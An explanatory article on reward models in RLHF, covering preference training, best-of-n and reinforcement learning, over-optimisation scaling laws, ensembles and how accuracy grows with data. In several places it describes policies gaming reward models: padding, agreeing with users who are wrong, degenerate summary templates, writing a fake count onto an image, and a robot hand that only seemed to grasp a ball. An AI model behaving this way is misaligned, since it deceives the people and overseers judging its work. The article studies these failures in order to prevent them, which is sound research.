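# Preference data and ensembles as defences against reward model over-optimisation

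## How reward models are trained and why they get exploited

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and an answer or a caption and a picture, and returns a number that estimates how much people would like that output. Developers use reward models to improve language and image models on tasks where nobody can write down a rule for quality, such as summarisation, and where a model produces too many outputs during training for people to judge them all. Developers collect human judgments on a limited set of outputs, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then use its scores to train the language or image model, which is called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

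A reward model makes mistakes, and training a policy to raise the model's score also trains the policy to exploit those mistakes.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference comparisons, each of which records a prompt, two outputs, and which output a person preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI built an early large collection for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They showed paid labelers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked them to pick the better summary. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

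These records are judgments on which people disagree. In that project, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, which is a worse problem than disagreement because it biases many records in the same direction.

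Turning comparisons into scores takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further apart the scores, the closer the probability gets to certainty. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred output and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is the average over all comparisons of

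−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the network currently gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler picks A. If the labeler picked A, the loss on this comparison is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler picked B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is nearly three times as steep. Each training step therefore widens the gap a little when the label agrees with the scores and narrows it much more when the label contradicts them, even if that label is a mistake.

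The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, and this has an odd consequence. Take any reward model r and add to every score a constant C(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The new gap is

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

which is the old gap. With C(x) = 100, the two summaries score 101.5 and 100.5, the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. So the data cannot settle where zero lies, and two reward models that fit the comparisons equally well may put the same output at 1.5 and at 101.5. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. For a single reward model the choice is harmless. It starts to matter when someone wants to combine the scores of several, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out: the lowest of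 five scores means little if each model has its own zero.

In practice the network is a pretrained language model with one extra layer on top that outputs the score. The recipe has barely changed in six years, though the scale has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists Bradley-Terry as the most common objective, and Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used it to train a reward model for images. They added a single linear layer to a 27-billion-parameter network that reads both text and images, and trained it on about 5 million votes from a public website where people compare generated images.

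### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, so it could have generated the same output without the reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual algorithm for language models is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the weights in many small steps. Reinforcement learning can also train diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise bit by bit. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treated each round of noise removal as one action and based the reward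 on the finished picture.

Both methods move the outputs away from what the starting policy would have produced, and the common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, one draws many outputs from the optimised policy, calculates how many times likelier each one is under that policy than under the starting policy, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats and is zero if the policy has not changed. At 5 nats, a typical output of the optimised policy is about e⁵, or 148, times likelier than it was under the starting policy.

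For best-of-n, the standard formula for distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which Eisenstein and colleagues note is strictly an upper bound. Choosing the best of 16 outputs gives 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. Distance grows only logarithmically with n, while the compute required grows in proportion to n. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, or 8.4 nats, which took roughly 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

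Reinforcement learning has no such natural brake, so developers add one. Instead of the bare score, the policy is trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting one and β a number the developer picks. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is β times the KL divergence. An output with a score of 2.0 that has become 20 times likelier pays β × 3.0, so with β at 0.1 it earns 1.7. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training.

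As Eisenstein and colleagues stress, the penalty makes the reward model's errors harder to reach but does not correct them. It also penalises real improvements as much as exploits, even though a developer with a trustworthy reward model would want the policy to move. These limitations are a good part of the case for making the reward model itself harder to exploit.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

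Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the KL penalty. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different penalty coefficient β, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labelers' approval fell while the reward model's predicted approval did not, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

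At the far end, at about 250 nats, the policy had found one high-scoring template and used it for every post. The summary for a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with strings of question marks, misspellings and swearing. A post about a password left saved on a work computer and another about old scars got summaries in nearly the same words, both ending with "pls halp". The summaries just about preserve the gist of each post. Best-of-n search could not feasibly get this far, since reaching 250 nats would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe.

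Language models usually fail in less obvious ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding and agreeing with a user who is wrong among the most common forms of reward hacking. Both are easy to miss because a reader may well like them at first.

For images, Ban and colleagues report the same curve with a far larger reward model and far more data. They optimised FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, against their reward model alone, and the score kept climbing while the real quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then declined. They also examined 205 failures of an improved version trained with additional checklist rewards for following the prompt. When asked for a picture in the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model kept the style, but the trained one drifted towards a photograph. The trained model also put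 garbled letters on a napkin when the prompt asked for no text. It still beat the original in most comparisons, so a policy can pick up exploits even as it improves overall.

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward, the score being optimised, keeps rising while true quality falls. Experiments often use the score from a much larger reward model, called the gold reward, to represent true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) similarly defines over-optimisation as the regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. It results from reward hacking, in which a policy exploits reward model errors to raise its score without improving quality.

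Eisenstein and colleagues use "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" for the same phenomenon, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call over-optimisation a special case of reward hacking. The wider term makes sense because a policy can also hack a reward that was not learned from preferences. For example, Black and colleagues used an off-the-shelf image-reading model to check whether a picture showed the requested number of animals, and their policy learned to write text resembling the number on the picture. One picture showed eight turtles below a garbled "six turtles".

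*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy ends up worse than the one it started from. A policy whose win rate climbs from 50% to 65% and then slips to 60% is over-optimised, but this definition does not count it as reward hacking because the policy is still better than it was before training.

Even a careful developer is unlikely to build a useful proxy that no policy can exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless. Developers can still influence how far a policy can optimise the proxy before quality starts to fall.

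### Where the errors come from, and two remedies

Gao and colleagues separate two mechanisms that matter here. The first is selection for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed around zero, and the error's variance is a quarter of the quality's. An output with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected quality of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 1.6. Selecting for high scores favours positive errors as well as high quality, so quality improves by less than the score does. Under this mechanism alone, though, expected quality never falls as the score rises.

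The fall needs another explanation, and they mainly suspect that the policy leaves the region the training data covered. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and a policy can keep adding words well past the point where they help. The summarisation project measured a case of this. Labelers had edited summaries to improve them, and when the edit also made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

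A reward model can barely detect some defects. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, built 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with a visible flaw. HPS, a widely used reward model for images, scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. Training a policy on such scores does very little to discourage flaws like duplicated limbs or bent tennis rackets, and the policy they trained produced both.

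The obvious remedy is to train a single reward model on more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues attributed their reward model's failure partly to its limited capacity and partly to its training data, which contained few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. The score is a guess for kinds of output that the comparisons don't cover, and new comparisons that cover them provide evidence for it. More comparisons also reduce the influence of any single mislabelled pair.

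The other remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one. It addresses the role of chance in training. Random numbers set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the comparisons, so a different random seed gives a different model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the seeds. On data similar to their training data, the models were almost equally accurate; the smallest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But two models built on separately pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time when each chose the best of 16 summaries.

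If a reward model's score is partly luck, averaging the scores of several models should help. Suppose a decent answer gets 1.0 from each of five reward models, while a bad one gets 3.0 from the first by accident and 0 from the other four. Best-of-n with the first model returns the bad answer. With the average of all five, the bad answer scores only 0.6, so best-of-n returns the decent one.

The training set for the summarisation project took thousands of hours of labelers' time. An ensemble can reuse the same comparisons and, as Coste and colleagues point out, needs only several rounds of fine-tuning on an existing network, which take little compute. But reusing the comparisons is also a weakness. If labelers favoured confident wrong answers, all five models in the ensemble learn to score those answers highly, and more comparisons from the same labelers would reinforce that preference. Where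 the comparisons have a gap, all five models have to extrapolate, and the ensemble is useful only to the extent that they extrapolate differently.

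## Measuring over-optimisation

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires a reliable measure of quality at many levels of optimisation. People can provide one, but their judgements are expensive to collect. Estimating a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 comparisons, so measuring quality at ten levels of optimisation for each of ten reward models takes nearly 40,000. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of people.

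### The gold-reward experiment

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, in which OpenAI trained an early instruction-following model.

The starting policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. It generated pairs of answers to the same instructions, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10,000 for testing, and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies learned only from the gold model's choices, not its scores, just as an ordinary reward model learns from people's choices.

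Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model is larger than the proxies in order to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

Gao and colleagues then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO with the KL penalty switched off. At each level of optimisation, they scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model and plotted the average scores against KL divergence. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting average.

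One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, a single sampled answer was a ramble about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. The answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Gold scores on a single prompt can vary sharply like this, but averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rises smoothly, peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

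### A whole best-of-n curve from one batch of samples

For best-of-n, the horizontal position of each point comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, and a short derivation shows what it assumes. Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs has to beat n − 1 others, which makes its density at u equal to n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

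KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n.

The derivation treats every output as a separate point on a continuous scale. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it can be badly wrong when outputs repeat. If a policy has only two possible outputs, equally likely and one better than the other, best-of-n can at most double the better one's probability, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

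They proved that the formula is close to exact when even the likeliest output has a probability far below 1/n². For n = 1,000, that is far below one in a million, which is realistic for paragraphs but not for yes-or-no answers. For short outputs, they propose an estimate based on p, the probability of the returned output under the starting policy. When p is tiny, the estimate matches the standard formula. When n is so large that the output was almost certain to be among the draws, the estimate is log(1/p), which gives the correct value of 0.69 in the two-output case.

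The vertical position takes more work. The obvious way to measure best-of-60,000 is to draw 60,000 answers, keep the winner and read off its gold score, which is a lot of computing for one number. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, gives a method that reuses the samples. Draw N answers and sort them by proxy score from worst to best. Then consider every possible subset of n answers. The answer at rank i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so the average gold score of the winners is

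Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold(i), summed over i from n to N,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and n = 2 there are six pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the lowest wins none. If their gold scores from the top down are 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate for best-of-2 is (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/6, or 0.58.

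The estimate is unbiased, and the same four answers can be reused for n = 1, 3 and 4. The estimate gets noisier as n approaches N, because at n = N it depends on a single answer per prompt.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

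R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how much each unit of d helps at first, and β measures how quickly further optimisation reduces the benefit. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to selection for noise, and the β term mainly to the policy leaving the region the training data covered.

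Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different functional forms, though the square root has some theory behind it. Aouad and colleagues proved that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy at a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this defect, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

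Each law has a peak where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of βd.

Suppose, for illustration, that best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs, and falls back to zero at d = 5 (25 nats). A proxy with half the β would peak at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, but no one could reach that peak by best-of-n, because n would have to be around 200 billion.

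If reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.48 when d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in β moves it a long way. If the true β were 0.18, the peak would be at 106 nats. A developer who plans a training run from a fitted curve should therefore treat the predicted peak as a rough guide.

Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n law on data they had not used to choose its form. They settled on the form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold rewards followed the curve. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker, because they chose its form with all the data in view and then checked that a curve fitted to the early part extended to the later part. They never found a satisfactory formula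 for the proxy reward.

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, and β alone changed, shrinking as the proxies grew. A developer can therefore train a few small reward models, measure their curves and estimate the peak for a larger one. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of training data.

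Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though the comparison covers only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about as wide. The researchers also warn that none of their policies was capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the laws may break down for policies that are.

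The reinforcement learning law can also be used to estimate how much fresh feedback would help. Suppose a developer splits the run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the stages' distances sum to d, the total gain is k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), which exceeds the gain from a single stage by βd log k. In the example above, four stages would add 0.2 × 7.4 × 1.39, or about 2, to a gain of 1.48. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions. Later work on repeated retraining, which Wang and colleagues review, found that it slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before.

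### What KL divergence can and cannot compare

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues switched the KL penalty back on at several strengths. Policies that had moved the same distance had the same gold reward with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not make optimisation safer. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early. At a given distance, the penalty did raise the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers suspect that this result is sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each step, and this slowed the drift even with no explicit penalty.

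Eisenstein and colleagues raise a related problem with curves that follow a single training run. A policy that reaches 20 nats midway through training may not be the best one at that distance, since longer training with a suitable penalty might find a better one. They therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty strength, roughly to convergence, and used the end points.

Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning by KL divergence is even riskier. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence to produce the same improvement, or the same damage. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, such as changing its favourite phrases, which increases the divergence without affecting the reward model's score or true quality. A small, well-aimed change can affect both while adding little divergence. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning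 on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Choosing the best of 60,000 outputs produces the same divergence, but the two methods have not necessarily put equal pressure on the reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two rewards, but its gold reward peaked higher. This plot is more useful to a developer choosing between optimisers. KL divergence works well for comparing reward models, such as an ensemble and a single model, under one optimiser with fixed settings.

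### A gold model is not a person

In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Most people would choose the sponge, but the pothole answer counts as an improvement because the experiment defines the gold score as the truth.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that its curves capture only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels. A deployed system is also affected by the mismatch between the labels and what people want. In their example, a robot hand trained on human feedback only seemed to grasp a ball, because the people judging it could not tell the difference. The peak in a gold-reward plot may therefore come later than the point where people would notice a decline.

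The problem gets worse when the gold model and the proxy share errors. If both favour longer answers, both scores rise as the policy pads its answers, and the plot shows steady progress even though the added text is filler. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real use.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect by picking the best of n outputs with one reward model and rescoring those outputs with others. Models built on the same pretrained network as the first gave clearly higher scores than models built on a different one, even though the pretraining runs differed only in their random seed. The difference persisted in larger models. They therefore question a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised against one and measured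 the results with the other. Separate data removes one source of shared error, but both models came from networks pretrained on the same text, so the test may have understated reward hacking.

Their main evaluator had the same weakness, since they had trained it on the same comparisons as the reward models under test. They added a second judge, a large general-purpose language model not trained on those comparisons, to choose the better of two answers. They ran it eight times in each order for every pair and took the majority verdict. Testing a reward model requires at least an evaluator with different training data and a different pretrained network. Even then, agreement between the evaluators is only weak evidence if both favour the same superficial features.

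### Checks against people and newer models

Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artefact of gold models. It is less certain that the fitted laws put the peak where human ratings would peak. *WebGPT* reports a partial check from 2021, in which a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted how people would rate best-of-n answers. The predictions held up to n = 64, or 3.2 nats. The researchers expected the second model to overrate the answers beyond some larger n, because the policy would eventually over-optimise it too.

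Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) make the closest comparison of such a law with human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used summaries, translations and stories, each rated by several people. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the others' ratings as the truth. In another, the proxy was a score from the language model GPT-4o. They "optimised" by giving more and more weight to the items that the proxy scored highly.

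For small amounts of optimisation, they derived that the human gain should be approximately

A√KL + B × KL.

When B is negative, this formula is the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, derived mathematically rather than by curve fitting. A equals √2 times the correlation between the proxy and human scores, times the standard deviation of the human scores. With human scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.5 gives an A of about 0.7. With both coefficients estimated on 30% of the items, the two-term formula predicted the gain on the remaining 70% with smaller errors than the A term alone.

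However, these tests stop at 0.10 nats, and even best-of-two sampling reaches 0.19. With the invented best-of-n coefficients used earlier, the β term at 0.10 nats would subtract only 0.02 from a gain of 0.32. So human ratings support the beginning of the curve but provide very little evidence about its peak. When Choi and colleagues trained an actual policy, the improvement was about half what the idealised reweighting gave at the same distance, and a reward model did the scoring in that case.

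Work with current models has mostly kept the gold-model design and scaled it up. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They used the same KL formula and estimator. Their main result concerns the amount of preference data, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that compare two stories and write a verdict. Some gave the verdict at once and others reasoned in writing first. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. On a fixed test, the reasoning models matched the gold model's choices more often than the others at every size. But policies trained against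 the models without reasoning reached a higher peak score from the gold model in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning model produced a better policy at an earlier stage of its training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at a later stage, when it was 82.3%. Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore cannot replace training a policy against the reward model and measuring the result.

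The gold model in this study also judged outputs without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by models like itself. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a highly rated policy opened with the same line, a repetition that a judge comparing two stories at a time can easily miss. Raychev and colleagues asked a different, much larger language model to compare outputs from the two kinds of policy. Those trained without reasoning won 42 of 80 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 63%, so the check neither confirms nor overturns the gold model's ranking.

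## How accuracy grows with preference data, and where it levels off

Developers deciding how many comparisons to collect usually look at held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score on comparisons kept out of training. Guessing gives 50%. Held-out accuracy is quick to measure and doesn't require training a policy, but Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model isn't always a better one to train a policy against.

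### A logarithmic fit

The best-known fit comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. On about 96,000 of these comparisons they trained and tested reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For a model with P parameters and D training comparisons, they found

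accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/(8·10⁴)).

A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would therefore reach 72%, because both logarithms are then zero.

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper Bai and colleagues put log(64) at about 4.2, so they use natural logarithms. Doubling the data therefore raises accuracy by 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.0 percentage point, and a tenfold increase raises it by 0.015 × 2.303, or 3.5 points. (In base 10 the gains would be only 0.5 and 1.5 points.) The summarisation project estimated a similar gain of 1.1 points per doubling, up to 65,000 comparisons, as cited in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024).

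Model size matters less than the amount of data in this fit. Making the model ten times larger adds 1.6 points, so doubling the data helps about as much as making the model 4.4 times larger.

A logarithm never levels off, but each extra point of accuracy takes nearly twice as many comparisons as the one before. Going from 72% to 80% by data alone would take about 17 million comparisons, far outside the range of the experiment. Bai and colleagues also measured the effect of D by tracking accuracy during single training runs, instead of training a separate model on each amount of data. All their models had first trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which probably raised accuracy at the start of the curve.

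The fit failed on a second dataset, the Reddit summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. The curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula described them. The researchers suspected a connection with the 6-billion-parameter model that had generated the data. Even on their own data, the trends became less regular once they mixed in comparisons about harmful replies. One point per doubling is a reasonable first guess for a chat dataset of this kind, but a developer with different data has to measure the slope again.

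### Four public datasets compared

Shen and colleagues measured how accuracy grows with preference data on four public datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. HH-RLHF is the public release of the Anthropic data just described. UltraFeedback contains answers that language models wrote and ranked, LMSYS contains votes from a website where people compare chatbots, and SafeRLHF contains comparisons about safety. The researchers trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on each dataset.

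Accuracy rose most on SafeRLHF, by between 2.4 and 4.7% per doubling of the preference data, depending on the model. Models needed at least half of the SafeRLHF data to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10 to 25% of the HH-RLHF data. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones.

Reporting accuracy as a percentage of final accuracy makes small samples look better than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. If the final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, which is about four fifths of the total gain over guessing. Even so, the models got most of their gain on HH-RLHF from the first quarter of the data.

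These results are for held-out comparisons from the same dataset. Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. There, more data often did not improve the score and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores at every sample size, HH-RLHF the best reasoning scores and SafeRLHF the best safety scores. In one comparison, a model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outscored one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

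Ten thousand comparisons are not always enough. Shen and colleagues point out that Meta still saw accuracy improve at 2.9 million comparisons when developing its language model Llama 2.

### Millions of comparisons

For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of paying for labels. They took pairs of answers to the same question, counted the one with more net votes as preferred, and collected about 15 million comparisons. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on these comparisons and tracked the loss on 12 test sets. Loss can rise while accuracy holds steady if the model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

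The loss curves fell into three groups. On test sets where one answer had a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a drift off topic, the loss kept falling as a power law at every model size. On six test sets with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the trend depended on model size. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. On the three test sets of subjective preferences, the loss flattened early or rose at every size. In direct tests, performance on these sets stopped improving at around 3 million comparisons.

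Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead started with 40 million comparisons that other groups had published, and worked on their quality. People checked a small part of the collection, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, using the human-checked ones as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the result, looked for more comparisons like those it got wrong, and repeated the process for eight rounds in total. Reward models then filtered the remaining millions without human help. About 26 million comparisons remained, and the researchers trained eight reward models on them, none larger than 8 billion parameters.

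They tested the value of this work on an early version of the collection, which had 16 million comparisons. The scores are averages over several reward model benchmarks.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
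| The same, plus rejected comparisons with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

The uncurated data added about two points in eight rounds. When Liu and colleagues then added 12 million more uncurated comparisons, the reward model was no better than the one they had started with. Removing comparisons through human-guided filtering added eight points, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

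The last row of the table suggests that the published data did so badly because many of its labels were the wrong way round. When people checked a sample of comparisons whose labels the final filter had reversed, they agreed with the reversal 92% of the time.

Pooling datasets didn't help either. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of about 40 popular public datasets, and another on all of them combined. The combined model scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best model trained on a single dataset. By contrast, 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Adding more curated data kept helping well beyond that point, though with diminishing returns. The final model, trained on all 26 million curated comparisons, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter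 model.

*WorldPM* also compares data sources at equal size. On RMB, a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4, a model trained on 800,000 comparisons from StackExchange votes scored 76.7, while one trained on the same number from Reddit votes scored 59.5. Under the logarithmic fit above, a gain of 17 points would take about 95,000 times as much data.

Some newer designs need far less preference data. *CDRRM* (2026) trains a language model to judge two answers against written criteria, whereas an ordinary reward model gives each output a single score. This judge stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, even when the training set grew to 20,000. The criteria provide much of the information it would otherwise have to learn from examples.

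### Why a curve flattens

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be. If a share q of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best possible model picks the majority's answer and matches a random person's label with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. The maximum accuracy is the average of this probability over all comparisons.

People often take the rate at which two labelers agree to be this ceiling, but the ceiling is usually higher. Two random labelers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If a is the average of this over all comparisons, the ceiling lies between

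a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

If two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if people are either unanimous or evenly split on each comparison, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every one. A reward model that levels off at 70% on such data has therefore not reached the ceiling.

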